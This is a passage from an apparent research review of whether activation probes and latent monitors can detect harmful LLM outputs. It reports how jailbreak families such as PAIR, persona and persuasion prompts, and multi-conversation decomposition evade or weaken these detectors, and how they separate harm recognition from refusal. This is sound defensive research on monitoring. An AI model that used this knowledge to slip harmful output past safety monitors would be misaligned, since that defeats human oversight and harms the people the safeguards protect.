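Harm often depends on facts outside the conversation, although so far we have assumed that a reader could in principle see it there. Suppose a locksmith and a burglar send a model the same question about how a type of lock fails. If the model gives both the same reply, every activation is the same too. Only the reply to the burglar does harm, so no function $f$ can assign the right answer to both, and the information version itself is false for harm of this kind. Similarly, the satay recipe is harmful to a guest with an allergy that nobody mentioned, and the model has no information about the allergy to represent.

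A string that looks like nonsense to one person can be a harmful message to another who knows how to read it. Glukhov and colleagues prove that if a censor must treat every disguised version of a message as it treats the original, and cannot know which disguises the reader understands, its only consistent policies are to allow every output or none. An activation detector has a slight advantage over a censor that sees only the final string, because a model that disguises a message on request may first represent it in plain form. The detector loses this advantage when the meaning exists only in an understanding between two people, because the model never computes that meaning.

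Harm can also come from combining answers. Glukhov and colleagues describe a user who asks for ordinary parts in separate conversations and knows how to assemble them into something the model would have refused to provide. The activations in each conversation are computed from that conversation alone, so a detector that reads them all correctly will classify each conversation as harmless. The harm depends on the user's plan, which was never an input. If the user asks for all the parts in one conversation, the model processes the earlier turns while it writes the later ones, so its activations can at least contain the combination.

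Pooling many conversations from one account would recover some of what is missing, but pooling their text would work as well as pooling their activations. Glukhov and colleagues suggest remedies from computer security, such as controlling who has access to a model and monitoring what users do over time. None of these requires reading activations.

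## Detection tests on jailbreak families the probe never saw

Researchers cannot work out by algebra which activations real inputs produce, so they have tested the common-detector version of the necessity claim by experiment. They train a probe on some kinds of text and test it on kinds it has not seen. Most of the jailbreaks in these tests come from people or programs that were trying only to get an answer out of the model, without considering any detector. Anyone who defends the necessity claim only for natural jailbreaks should therefore expect the probes to do well.

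### Training on plain text and testing on jailbreaks

The best result for the claim is the baseline that Bailey and colleagues measured on Llama-3-8B-Instruct before they attacked their own probes. They trained the probes on the harmful requests and replies that Zou and colleagues had used for circuit breaking. The harmless examples came from UltraChat, a large set of everyday questions, and XSTest, a set of questions that sound dangerous but aren't, such as how to kill a Python process. The training data contained no jailbreaks.

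The test applied seven kinds of attack to harmful requests and kept only the attempts that an automatic grader judged to have produced a useful harmful reply. This selection suits the necessity claim, since a refused attempt produces no harmful output to detect. The table gives recall at 1% false positives, in percent, for ordinary linear probes and for the simpler method of subtracting average activations.

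| Jailbreak type | Linear probe, prompt | Linear probe, reply | Subtraction, prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG suffixes | 92 | 96 | 16 |
| PAIR rewrites | 64 | 95 | 0 |
| AutoDAN (evolved templates) | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Many-shot (long lists of example exchanges) | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Multi-turn | 76 | 90 | 33 |
| Prefilled start of the reply | 100 | 99 | 99 |
| Miscellaneous | 59 | 88 | 29 |

The linear probe that read the reply caught 95% of jailbreaks on average, and a small neural network caught 96%. The probes that read only the last token of the prompt were less consistent across jailbreak types. The linear one caught 92% of the median type but missed more than a third of the PAIR prompts.

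The gibberish GCG suffixes were easier to detect from the prompt than PAIR's fluent rewrites, and the linear probe detected every AutoDAN prompt, though these also come from an automated search. Automated search alone did not get an attack past the probe, but the results were very different when the search also optimised for a lower probe score.

The subtraction method did badly on prompts, although the same calculation gives the harmfulness direction that Zhao and colleagues studied. A direction can separate harmful from harmless requests on average and still be nearly useless as a detector, because recall at 1% false positives depends on the few harmless prompts that score highest.

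*AttentionSwitch* (2026) reports similar transfer for a different kind of defence, which adjusts a few of a model's attention heads so that the model refuses attacks. A version trained only on plain harmful requests rejected 96.4% of attacks on average, against 96.6% for a version that also saw human-written jailbreaks and GCG suffixes. However, the version trained only on plain requests had an over-refusal rate of 10.3%. These results measure refusals, so they support the claim about probes only indirectly.

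In the test by Bailey and colleagues, only the attacks were new to the probes. The harmful requests and the harmless prompts used to set the threshold came from the same collection as the training data. The harmless prompts also were not wrapped in jailbreaks, so the test does not show whether a probe would flag an innocent question inside an elaborate role-play.

### Predicting which attacks succeed

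Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2024), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, got what looks like the opposite result. They applied 35 attack methods to 300 harmful requests on five open models, and trained probes on the activation at the last token of the prompt, averaged over layers. When the test prompts came from attack methods also used in training, the probes were over 80% accurate on three of the models and at least 70% on the other two. They then took the ten most successful methods, left one out of training at a time, and tested on that one. Average accuracy was typically under 70%, many probes did worse than guessing, and only a small share passed 80%. Accuracy on unseen attacks stayed higher only for Ministral-8B, which they describe as a model without safety fine-tuning.

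These probes predicted whether the model went along with a harmful request, not whether the request was harmful. Every prompt in the dataset contains a harmful request, so a perfect harmfulness detector would flag them all and score 50% on a balanced set of successful and failed jailbreaks. A probe could therefore do well in the test by Bailey and colleagues and badly in this one without contradiction.

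To do worse than guessing, a probe has to learn a feature that correlates with success in the training attacks and with failure in the new one. For example, if long prompts mostly succeed in nine attacks and mostly fail in the tenth, a probe that relies on length will misclassify most cases in the tenth. Some individual scores may also be based on few successful jailbreaks. The most successful attack on Llama-3.2-3B worked on 14% of requests, or about 42 out of 300.

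The result counts against the idea that one state, already visible in the prompt, precedes every harmful answer. Kirch and colleagues conclude that different jailbreaks exploit different features. They also showed that these features affect behaviour. Shifting activations towards what a non-linear probe associated with successful attacks nearly doubled the baseline success rate. But this evidence covers activations only up to the end of the prompt, whereas Zou and colleagues' claim is about the states a model uses while it writes the harmful output.

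Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Wrong Thing*, measured both labels on the same prompts. They trained a detector to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones, using attention weights, which determine how much each token draws on earlier ones. They then had Llama-3.1-8B answer 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests, each given once plainly and once inside a jailbreak wrapper. They scored the detector by AUROC, or AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

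Wrapping raised the share of harmful requests that got a harmful reply from 5% to 27% and lowered the detector's AUC for harmfulness from 0.936 to 0.803. Among the 100 wrapped harmful requests, the harmfulness score had an AUC of 0.220 for predicting success, which means a randomly chosen failed attack scored higher than a randomly chosen successful one about 78% of the time. With a threshold meant to flag 5% of harmless prompts, the detector flagged 31 of the 73 failed attacks but only 4 of the 27 successful ones.

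This is stronger evidence against the claim that harm must show in the activations than Kirch and colleagues' result, because the detector was looking for harm and did worst on the cases that mattered. The reversal held across three target models, seven attack families and two automatic judges. But it applies to detectors that read the prompt, and this one read attention weights instead of activations. A probe on the reply might have caught many of the 23 that got through.

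Luo and colleagues also trained a probe on labels for whether each jailbreak succeeded, as Kirch and colleagues had. It reached an AUC of 0.930 on wrapped harmful prompts and 0.875 on a family of wrappers left out of training, but only 0.725 on WildJailbreak, a public collection of jailbreak prompts. The probe's ability to predict success therefore carried over to similar templates, but less well to more varied prompts.

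### Harmless prompts in a harmful form

The tests so far use new attacks but mostly the same kind of request. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) instead tested probes on new sets of undisguised harmful requests, without jailbreaks. They trained each probe on the last token's activation in the last layer, using everyday instructions as harmless examples and one collection of harmful questions as harmful examples. Accuracy on new prompts from the same sources was at least 98%. They then tested the probes on AdvBench and HarmBench, two standard lists of harmful requests. On Llama-3.1-8B, a probe trained on one collection recognised 41.7% of AdvBench and 29.0% of HarmBench, and a probe trained on another recognised 15.2% and 7.5%. On Gemma-3-27B, one probe recognised none of HarmBench.

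To find out what the probes had learned instead, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite the harmful prompts as innocent ones with the same grammar and length, such as changing "How to make a bomb" to "How to make a bread". A probe that detects harm should classify the rewritten prompts as harmless. A probe on Llama-3.1-8B that had been 99.5% accurate on the original AdvBench prompts did so for only 20.6% of the rewritten ones. Across three models and four lists of harmful prompts, the figure ranged from 8% to 37%.

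GPT-4o then paraphrased the innocent versions, changing their form but keeping their meaning. The same probe now classified 96.0% of the paraphrases as harmless. The requests in both sets are equally innocent, so the change in form must explain most of the change in the probe's classifications.

This control does not show that the probes ignored harm altogether. The training data had no innocent prompts in the same form as the harmful ones, so form predicted the label as well as harm did. The errors on rewritten prompts are also false alarms, and a probe that flags bread recipes may still catch every bomb recipe written in the same form. The probes missed harmful requests from AdvBench and HarmBench, which were written in a form not learned in training.

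A classifier can also do well on these collections without using a language model. Wang and colleagues trained a naive Bayes classifier, which only counts words and short word sequences, and it was 84% to 100% accurate on the combinations where the probes had been nearly perfect. A probe's near-perfect score on these collections is therefore weak evidence that activations reveal harm.

Yet when Wang and colleagues asked the models directly whether prompts were safe, the models classified 96.5% to 100% of each collection correctly, including AdvBench and HarmBench. A model can evidently work out that a request is harmful. The probes read activations from models that had not been asked about safety, so either the models had not yet worked out whether the request was harmful, or the probes had not learned where in the activations to find that information.

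### How a probe reads style

A toy example reproduces both kinds of error. Let an activation have two numbers, one for harm and one for style, where 3 means a curt command and 0 means a chatty question. Suppose all the harmful training prompts are curt, at (1, 3), and all the harmless ones are chatty, at (0, 0). The linear probe that leaves the widest gap between the two groups weighs style three times as heavily as harm:

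$$z = h_{\text{harm}} + 3\,h_{\text{style}} - 5.$$

The squashing function from earlier turns $z$ into a score.

| Prompt | Activation | $z$ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, curt (as in training) | (1, 3) | 5 | 0.99 |
| Harmless, chatty (as in training) | (0, 0) | −5 | 0.01 |
| Harmless, curt (a rewritten prompt) | (0, 3) | 4 | 0.98 |
| Harmful, chatty (a new source) | (1, 0) | −4 | 0.02 |

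The probe classifies new prompts from the training sources perfectly, but it flags the harmless curt prompt and misses the harmful chatty one. The activation contains a clean harm signal, but the probe gives it little weight because style varied more in training. Including harmless curt prompts in the training data would have made the probe give harm more weight. Bailey and colleagues did something similar by training on the harmless part of XSTest. Wang and colleagues did not, and their probes flagged 40% to 80% of those questions.

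More varied training data does not always help. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) describes a probe trained on AdvBench that flagged only 12% of XSTest's harmless questions, so it was not simply reacting to violent words. But it gave XSTest's harmful questions an average score of 0.49, against 0.97 for AdvBench prompts. Adding a second source of harmful training prompts raised the average for harmful XSTest questions to 0.89, but it also raised the average for harmless ones from 0.21 to 0.61, and the false alarm rate rose from 12% to 64%. The AUC hardly changed, from 0.79 to 0.78, because the new data raised the scores of both groups without separating them any better.

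Some of the drop Wang and colleagues found could be of this type. They report accuracy at the threshold fixed in training. If the scores move to one side of that threshold, a probe can lose nearly all its accuracy even though it still ranks harmful prompts above harmless ones. A defender could fix this by choosing a new threshold, but would need examples of the new kind of prompt to do so.

One way to check whether a probe detects style rather than harm is to test whether it separates two collections of harmless text. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) did this with a probe on an early layer. The probe separated the two harmless collections with an AUC of 0.866 but harmful from harmless prompts with an AUC of only 0.643, so it was mostly detecting topic. A probe on a middle layer of the same model separated harmful from harmless prompts with an AUC of 0.933. Wang and colleagues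 had found similar failures with probes on the first, middle and last layers, so choosing a better layer may help but not solve the problem in general.

The same doubt applies to visual evidence. In *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace*, Kadali and Papalexakis (2026) plotted compressed activations from eight models and found that jailbreak and ordinary prompts form clearly separate clusters. But jailbreak prompts are often long and full of instructions, so they would form their own cluster even if the model represented nothing about harm.

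### Leaving out a whole dataset

*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) measures how much this inflates published results. Fomin, who works at the security company Zenity, collected about 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets of harmful requests, jailbreaks, prompt injections (instructions hidden in material that a model processes for a user) and harmless text. Probes are usually trained on part of each dataset and tested on the rest. Fomin instead held out one whole dataset at a time for testing. For linear probes on Llama-3.1-8B, AUC fell from 0.996 to 0.912, and across four models the drop ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 points.

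Eleven of the datasets are entirely malicious or entirely harmless, so a probe can get the label right by identifying the dataset. A classifier reading the activations of Llama-3.1-8B identified the dataset correctly 96.6% of the time. The probes' reliance on dataset style may explain part of the gap, and Fomin found that 28% to 44% of the most influential features depended on which datasets were in the training data. But training methods intended to suppress such features did not close the gap, so some of it probably has another cause, perhaps that harmful prompts from different sources ask for different things.

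A detector with an AUC of 0.912 can still perform poorly in deployment. David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, ran the same kind of test on 13 datasets and three open models, one of them again Llama-3.1-8B, and also reported recall at 1% false positives. On Llama-3.1-8B, their plain probe had an AUC of 0.917 for WildJailbreak but a recall of 18%. That is far below the 92% median of Bailey and colleagues, though the two figures are not directly comparable, because David and Fomin counted WildJailbreak prompts as malicious whether or not they would have worked, and their probe read only the prompt.

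The proposed improvement builds on the finding that models judge harm well when asked. The system adds a short instruction after the user's message, telling the model to classify the input as malicious or benign. It reads the probe at the end of that instruction, then removes the instruction so that the model's reply to the user doesn't change. The table shows recall at 1% false positives, averaged over the nine datasets with malicious prompts, with each dataset left out of training when it is tested.

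| Model | Average recall, plain probe | Average recall, with instruction | WildJailbreak, plain | WildJailbreak, with instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 31% | 51% | 18% | 43% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 30% | 35% | 12% | 19% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 18% | 42% | 8% | 35% |

The gains are large on two of the models, but the probes still miss about half or more of the malicious prompts. Results vary a lot between datasets. On Qwen, adding the instruction cut recall from 15% to under 1% on Mosscap, a set of attempts to extract a secret password. David and Fomin call recall at this threshold noisy, and they are more confident that the instruction improves it than in the size of the gain. They also tested probes that pool many tokens, as Google's do, and the instruction raised their AUC by up to about five points.

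On Gemma they computed a separate malicious direction for each source of attacks and compared the directions by cosine, which is 1 for directions that agree and 0 for directions at right angles. The average cosine was 0.18 without the instruction, so the directions had little in common, and 0.90 with it. The instruction also raised the AUC from 0.74 to 0.93 when a direction built from the other sources was used to separate an unseen source from harmless prompts. The corresponding AUCs for Llama and Qwen were already 0.93 and 0.96 without the instruction and barely changed with it.

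In one of the three models, harmful prompts from different sources had no common direction until the model was instructed to classify them. This fits the account of usable information better than the idea that harm always shows in the activations. But an instruction with the meaningless labels A and B improved the AUC about as much as one with the real labels. David and Fomin do not claim that their probe detects harmfulness, and they leave open why a meaningless classification should help.

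### Detecting the disguise instead

Many fluent jailbreaks keep a harmful goal and change how the user presents it. In *Hiding in Plain Text*, Farzam, Behabahani and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to split an activation into a part for the goal and a part for the framing. For training data, they had GPT-4.1 put the same goal into many framings and the same framing around many goals, which gave 6,269 prompts. Their detector uses only the framing part. It models how harmless prompts are typically framed and flags any prompt whose framing is further from typical than that of 95% of harmless prompts.

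The detector's accuracy ranged from 74% to 94% over eight models, using the best layer for each. JBShield, an earlier activation-based method, reached 59% to 75%. The comparison used the splitting network's training data, so it does not show how well the detector would work on an unseen family of jailbreaks. The split is also incomplete, since on Llama-3-8B differences in framing explained 22% of the variation in the framing part and differences in goal explained 18%.

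The method deliberately detects unusual framing instead of harm. It could therefore miss a plain harmful request and flag a harmless one with an unusual framing, such as a novelist's. It may be a sensible way to catch PAIR-style attacks, but its success would show that disguises look unusual, not that harm must show in a model's activations. Because it relies on form by design, it does not fix the weakness that Wang and colleagues found.

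### What a held-out test can establish

A held-out test estimates the average recall on one collection of jailbreaks. The necessity claim is that no harmful output escapes, so rare misses matter as much as common ones. If a probe misses one natural jailbreak in a thousand, a test on 300 of them will find no miss about 74% of the time, because $0.999^{300} \approx 0.74$. Someone who makes 1,000 independent attempts will get at least one past the probe about 63% of the time.

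For new families the evidence is thinner still, because the sample size is the number of families, not the number of prompts. Suppose the seven families that Bailey and colleagues tested were a random draw from all the families people will ever invent, and that the probe passed on every one. If 35% of all families escaped the probe, seven passes in a row would happen about 5% of the time, since $0.65^7 \approx 0.05$. So at 95% confidence, we can rule out only failure rates above about 35%. The seven were also not a random draw, since researchers test attacks that are already well known.

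Better controls would make these tests more informative. *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (2026) lists several, including checks on whether a probe fires because of a template's length or its common words. It also recommends measuring how often the probe fires on replies that a judge has labelled harmful, so that failed attacks don't count as successes for the detector. Bailey and colleagues did this, which is one reason their baseline is still the best evidence for the claim. But none of these tests has combined this measurement with harmless prompts in the same wrappers as the jailbreaks and harmful requests from new sources.

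The linear probe that read the whole reply missed about one in ten successful multi-turn jailbreaks and one in eight of the miscellaneous ones, though none were designed to evade it. For these probes, then, the claim that one detector catches every harmful output is false for ordinary jailbreaks as well as optimised ones. A defender has to argue either that one detector catches nearly every harmful output or that a better probe would catch them all.

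## Experiments on what the model judges to be harmful

The judgement version of the necessity claim holds that the model itself represents the request or the reply as harmful, and a successful probe is not enough to support it. Researchers test this version by changing the activations and checking whether the model then behaves as if its judgement had changed. Much of this work builds on Zhao and colleagues' July 2025 experiments on the open models Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2-7B.

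### Two token positions

The experiments started when Zhao and colleagues noticed that models refused fewer harmful requests without the fixed tokens that chat software adds after the user's last word. Leaving these tokens out lowered the refusal rate from 100% to 85% on Llama-2, from 98% to 81% on Qwen2 and from 96% to 59% on Llama-3. The tokens contain nothing about the request, which the model has already read in full by the user's last word. Zhao and colleagues guessed that the model registers the harm by that word and forms its refusal only at the fixed tokens.

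Most requests can't test this guess, because models usually refuse the harmful ones and accept the harmless ones. The informative cases are the exceptions, so they collected harmful requests that a model had accepted and harmless ones that it had refused. Llama-3, for instance, refused a question about "strangle" options, a type of financial trade. For each exception they computed a score at each layer:

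$$s(h) = \cos(h, \mu_{\text{harmful}}) - \cos(h, \mu_{\text{harmless}}).$$

Here $h$ is the activation, $\mu_{\text{harmful}}$ is the average activation of 100 harmful requests that the model refused, and $\mu_{\text{harmless}}$ is the average for 100 harmless requests that it accepted. If an activation has a cosine similarity of 0.62 with the harmful average and 0.55 with the harmless one, it scores 0.07 and counts as harmful.

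At the user's last word, the harmful requests that the model had accepted mostly scored as harmful, and the harmless requests that it had refused mostly scored as harmless. At the last fixed token, the scores instead mostly matched whether the model had refused the request. Zhao and colleagues also tested neighbouring tokens, and the user's last word was the only position where the scores matched harmfulness for both kinds of request on all three models.

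### Steering, and the reply-inversion task

Sorting shows only a correlation, so Zhao and colleagues also intervened on the model. They took the harmfulness direction from the user's last word and the refusal direction from the last fixed token. The two directions had an average cosine of about 0.1, so they were nearly at right angles. They then steered the model by adding a direction to its activations while it ran.

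On Llama-3, the harmfulness direction made the model refuse up to 94% of harmless requests, and the refusal direction up to 100%. The harmfulness direction had a much weaker effect on the other two models. Refusals can't distinguish the two directions, since a model could refuse because it judges the request harmful or because something has pushed it towards the words of a refusal.

The reply-inversion task distinguishes between these explanations. The prompt describes what the user wants, asks whether it could cause harm, and tells the model to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise, so a model that judges the request harmful has to give the agreeable answer. Adding a direction that represents this judgement to a harmless request should change "No" to "Certainly", whereas adding one that only makes refusing words more likely should leave "No" in place.

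The results matched this division. Adding the harmfulness direction to harmless requests moved answers towards "Certainly", but adding the refusal direction generally left them at "No". With harmful requests, subtracting the harmfulness direction made the model answer "No", but subtracting the refusal direction did not.

This is good evidence that the model makes a judgement in the sense the necessity claim requires. Zhao and colleagues computed the harmfulness direction from ordinary requests, with no question about harm attached, so the model had this information without being prompted for it. Changing the information also changed the model's answer, so a probe that reads this direction picks up information the model can use.

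Some of the difference between the effects of the harmfulness and refusal directions could come from where the researchers added them. They added the harmfulness direction only to the tokens before the question, but added the refusal direction to every token because it had almost no effect otherwise. They also reworded the question for Llama-3, since small models sometimes ignored it and answered the original request.

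Another worry is that any large enough disturbance might flip some answers. In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) ran a reply-inversion test on two newer models. Steering along the harmfulness direction flipped 33% of answers on Qwen2.5-14B and 23% on Llama-3.1-8B. But in a comparison with a random direction of the same size on the Llama model, the harmfulness direction flipped no answers and pushed them towards "safe". He bases his causal claim only on the Qwen result.

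### Whether the model needs the direction

Steering shows that a direction can produce a behaviour, but not that the model uses the direction when nobody interferes. To test that, a researcher has to delete the direction and see whether the behaviour disappears.

The earlier toy example, with one number for harm and one for style, shows how the two tests can disagree. Suppose the model refuses whenever the harm number is above 0.5. The average harmful training prompt is at (1, 3), with harm first and style second, and the average harmless one is at (0, 0), so subtracting the averages gives the direction (1, 3). Adding this direction to a harmless prompt at (0, 0) produces (1, 3), and the model refuses, so the steering test succeeds. A harmful prompt in a chatty style is at (1, 0). Its component along (1, 3) is (0.1, 0.3), and deleting that leaves (0.9, −0.3). The model still refuses because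 the harm number is 0.9, so the deletion test fails. The direction includes some of what the model uses, but most of it is style.

Reblitz-Richardson deleted the refusal direction in OLMo-3-7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. The refusal rate fell from 25% to zero, while accuracy on moral judgements fell only from 75% to 73%, which supports the separation of refusal from judgement. On Llama-3.1-8B the same operation lowered judgement accuracy from 75% to 60%, and deleting random directions did not cause this drop, so refusal and judgement overlap more in that model.

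He also tested what refusal depends on by swapping part of the activations between matched pairs of requests. On OLMo-3, swapping only the part inside a group of 16 moral directions reproduced 66% of the full swap's effect on moral judgement but 24% of its effect on refusal. Swapping along a single harm direction did about as well for refusal, at 33%. On Llama-3.1-8B, refusal depended on the broader moral content about as much as judgement did. The OLMo-3 figures come from 42 pairs, and the uncertainty range for the gap between judgement and refusal includes zero, but the share for refusal stayed low in a second batch of pairs.

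The direct test of the judgement version would be to delete the harmfulness direction and check whether the model still recognises harm. The reply-inversion task comes close by subtracting the direction. But subtraction moves every activation by the same amount, so it can push a request past neutral and make it look actively harmless, which is again a form of steering.

### How jailbreaks differ

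Zhao and colleagues next averaged the score over all layers, called this average the model's belief, and computed it for successful jailbreaks. GCG suffixes and prompting templates mostly lowered the refusal score. In many cases the harmfulness score stayed high, so the model answered requests that its activations still represented as harmful. Persuasion prompts sometimes turned the harmfulness score negative, which would mean that the model judged the request harmless.

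They then used the harmfulness score as a detector, called Latent Guard, and compared it with Llama Guard 3, a separate language model that Meta trained to classify unsafe text. Each cell below shows Latent Guard's accuracy in percent, with Llama Guard 3's in brackets.

| Prompts | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks with optimised suffixes | 100 (100) | 91.0 (99.2) | 100 (97.8) |
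| Persuasion jailbreaks | 41.6 (0) | 65.0 (6.8) | 75.0 (17.8) |
| Template jailbreaks | 100 (76.0) | 100 (50.0) | 53.5 (91.4) |
| Plain harmful requests the model accepted | 93.9 (45.5) | 59.3 (37.3) | 54.6 (59.4) |
| Harmless requests the model refused | 100 (84.4) | 78.5 (50.0) | 91.6 (50.0) |

Persuasion prompts are the closest of the three jailbreak types to what a person would write, but they were harder to detect than suffixes or templates in every comparison except with templates on Qwen2. This is the opposite of what we would expect if the necessity claim held only for natural jailbreaks. Latent Guard caught at least 91% of the suffixes, which came from an automated search that did not take detectors into account.

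The row of plain requests may be worse for the claim, because these prompts contain no jailbreak and Latent Guard still missed more than 40% of them on two of the three models. In the last row, Latent Guard wrongly flagged about one in five of the harmless requests that Llama-3 had refused. These cases are deliberately difficult, so the false positive rate on ordinary traffic should be lower, but the accuracies in the table are not recall at a 1% false positive rate.

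Activations still had a clear advantage over text on the persuasion prompts. Llama Guard caught none of them on Llama-2 and fewer than one in five on the other two models.

Some persuasion jailbreaks may also be less harmful than the requests they came from. In Zhao and colleagues' example, a request to plan a break-in to a government database becomes an exercise about preventing one. They counted a request as accepted if the reply contained none of a list of refusal phrases, so a model that wrote a bland essay on computer security would count as jailbroken, even though it could fairly have judged the prompt harmless. Finding out how many of the misses are of this kind would require grading the replies.

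### Readings of the same attack at different positions

Other studies also find that jailbreaks differ, though their results depend on which position they read. *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used the same two positions as Zhao and colleagues on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. Persona prompts (a form of role-play) kept the harmfulness reading high and suppressed the refusal reading. PAIR rewrites did the opposite, and prompts that hide the request in a programming task suppressed both. In the Llama model, the harmfulness and refusal directions were closely aligned around the twelfth layer and nearly at right angles in the late layers, so a study that reads only the middle layers could miss the difference between them.

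*JailbreakScope* (He, Wang and colleagues) tested seven jailbreak methods on five models with probes on the prompt's last token. On Llama-2-7B, prompts from three methods that wrap the request in a story or a coding task looked safe at every layer. Prompts from PAIR and another automated method looked safe in the early layers but harmful by the last ones.

The high reading that He et al. found for PAIR seems to contradict Chua et al., who found a low harmfulness reading. The difference is probably due to the token position, since He et al. read the one where, according to Zhao et al., refusal shows more than harm. When He et al. translated the directions of two of their three probes into words, one end gave "Sure" and the other "Sorry" and "cannot". A high reading for PAIR at that position agrees with the active refusal direction that Chua et al. measured.

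But Chua et al. measured PAIR prompts that had worked, so the model answered even though the refusal direction was active. An active refusal direction at the end of the prompt therefore doesn't mean the model has decided to refuse. He et al. give a similar warning about their own probes: separable activations don't show that a model relies on the separation when it refuses.

The strength of the effect also depends on the model. *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (2024) found that jailbreaks lowered the harmfulness reading at the end of the request by a large amount in Vicuna 13B and by much less in MPT 7B. On Qwen 14B, one persona prompt succeeded about 97% of the time with a less pronounced drop in the reading.

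### Two routes to a harmful answer

In most of these cases, the model either never registers the harm or registers it and answers anyway. A harmfulness detector can catch only the second kind of jailbreak.

Safety training teaches a model to refuse what it recognises as harmful, so the jailbreaks that succeed are those the model doesn't recognise as harmful or those that break the link between recognition and refusal. Suppose 1,000 harmful prompts reach a model, which recognises the harm in 900 of them and refuses 90% of those. It answers the other 90, plus the 100 in which it recognised no harm. A detector that catches every case of recognised harm would catch 90 of the 190 harmful answers, or 47%.

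If further training then raises the refusal rate on registered harm to 99%, the model is safer, but the same detector catches only 9 of its 109 remaining harmful answers, or 8%. Attackers add to this effect by keeping and sharing the prompts that work. This may partly explain why the detector Luo and colleagues tested gave successful jailbreaks lower harm scores than failed ones.

In *HARC*, Chua and colleagues tried to repair the link by training models so that activations on harmful inputs lie along both directions together. They reasoned that an attacker would then have to suppress both. Average attack success fell by a factor of 4.7 on Llama-3.1-8B and 4.8 on Qwen2.5-7B. They also trained on ordinary refusals, so we can't attribute the whole reduction to the coupling.

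This repair does not help when the model fails to represent a prompt as harmful. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026), which studies encoded requests, notes that a developer needs more or better safety data if the model has lost its representation of harm, but needs to repair how the model uses that representation if it is intact. Refusal rates look the same in both cases. The paper's attempt to distinguish them with a probe failed, and it reports the failure as a defect instead of a finding.

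A model may answer an undisguised harmful request in a language with little safety training data when it would refuse the same request in English. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) studied a multilingual model covering English and several Indian languages and found a weak harm signal in the middle layers that was shared across the languages. The change in activations associated with refusal was nearly at right angles to that signal and grew much larger in the late layers. On this account, the model detects harm about equally in each language but refuses unevenly. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) gives the same diagnosis in its title.

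Retraining a model to comply has a similar effect. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned models on 50 to 400 examples of harmful requests with compliant answers. The models began accepting new harmful requests, but the harmfulness score for those requests barely changed. This is one of the more encouraging results for defending against tampering, though it covers only one narrow kind of fine-tuning.

### Judging the reply while writing it

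Most of these readings come from the prompt, before the model has written anything. Chua and colleagues tested whether a model that represents a harmful request as harmless comes to represent the harm once it starts to answer. They averaged activations over the first 32 tokens of the reply and computed new harmfulness and refusal directions there. For persona prompts and PAIR, the harmfulness and refusal readings were both strong, close to those for ordinary harmful replies. For the programming disguise, they were weaker but still distinguishable from those for harmless replies. The PAIR result fits the detection tests of Bailey and colleagues, whose linear probe caught far more PAIR jailbreaks from the reply than from the prompt.

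Chua and colleagues conclude that the model recognises harmful content as it writes it, but their measurement doesn't fully support this. They computed the reply's harmfulness direction by subtracting the average activation over harmless replies from the average over harmful ones. Those replies differ in content as well as in harm, so a model writing about break-ins could score high because of the topic alone. They ran no reply-inversion task for the reply, so the result is better evidence that the model detects harmful content than that it judges the content to be harmful.

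*Breaking Refusal in the First Half* gives some evidence that a harm signal can influence the reply. It studied a jailbreak that changes only how the reply begins, so it could not change how the model read the prompt. The prompts the model complied with scored just as harmful as the ones it refused. Adding a harmfulness direction to the activations during the reply restored refusals on 48% of harmful prompts in a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, while a random direction of the same size restored them on 14%. The harm signal therefore has an effect of its own, but the effect of a random direction accounts for nearly a third of the total.

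### Directions for different kinds of harm

A model may represent harmfulness along different directions for different kinds of request, even if it judges every request correctly. Zhao and colleagues computed separate harmfulness and refusal directions for different risk categories. On Qwen2, the harmfulness direction for a category covering hate, harassment and violence had an average cosine similarity of 0.6 with the harmfulness directions of the other categories. The category's refusal direction was closer to the other refusal directions, with an average of 0.89.

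These differences matter when steering the model. In the reply-inversion task, the researchers subtracted harmfulness directions on harmful requests from the hate category, to make the model answer that the requests were harmless. The hate direction and the adult-content direction each did this for 100% of requests, the political-campaigning direction for 32%, and the average direction over all categories for 52%. A developer who pools all the harmful training data and subtracts means gets an average direction, which controlled only about half of the judgements on these requests.

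In an exploratory online report, Maruyama and Pace followed seven categories of harm through the training of Olmo 3 7B. The categories had related but distinct directions from early in training and never merged into one. Privacy violations stayed furthest from the rest. Even near the start of training, before the model could have learned much about harm, the directions separated harmful from harmless prompts almost perfectly. When Maruyama and Pace had a language model rewrite the test prompts with different words, the early AUC fell from above 0.9 to between 0.6 and 0.8. Much of the early separation therefore came from shared vocabulary, which could also explain part of the apparent geometry of the categories.

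A detector may work better when a model's harm categories overlap. The categories were more alike in Llama-2 than in Qwen2 and Llama-3, and Latent Guard transferred best on Llama-2. On a set of texts that OpenAI uses to test content moderation, Latent Guard caught 80% to 94% of harmful texts per category on Llama-2, but only 20% to 53% on the two newer models. Zhao and colleagues suggest that more capable models may distinguish kinds of harm more finely. If so, a single harm direction could become a worse detector as models improve, even if their judgement gets better.

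### What a position in a cluster measures

The "belief" score compares an activation with two averages that the researchers chose. Its sign depends on which examples went into those averages, whereas the word "belief" suggests something the model holds regardless of who measures it. Even a request that resembles neither group gets a score.

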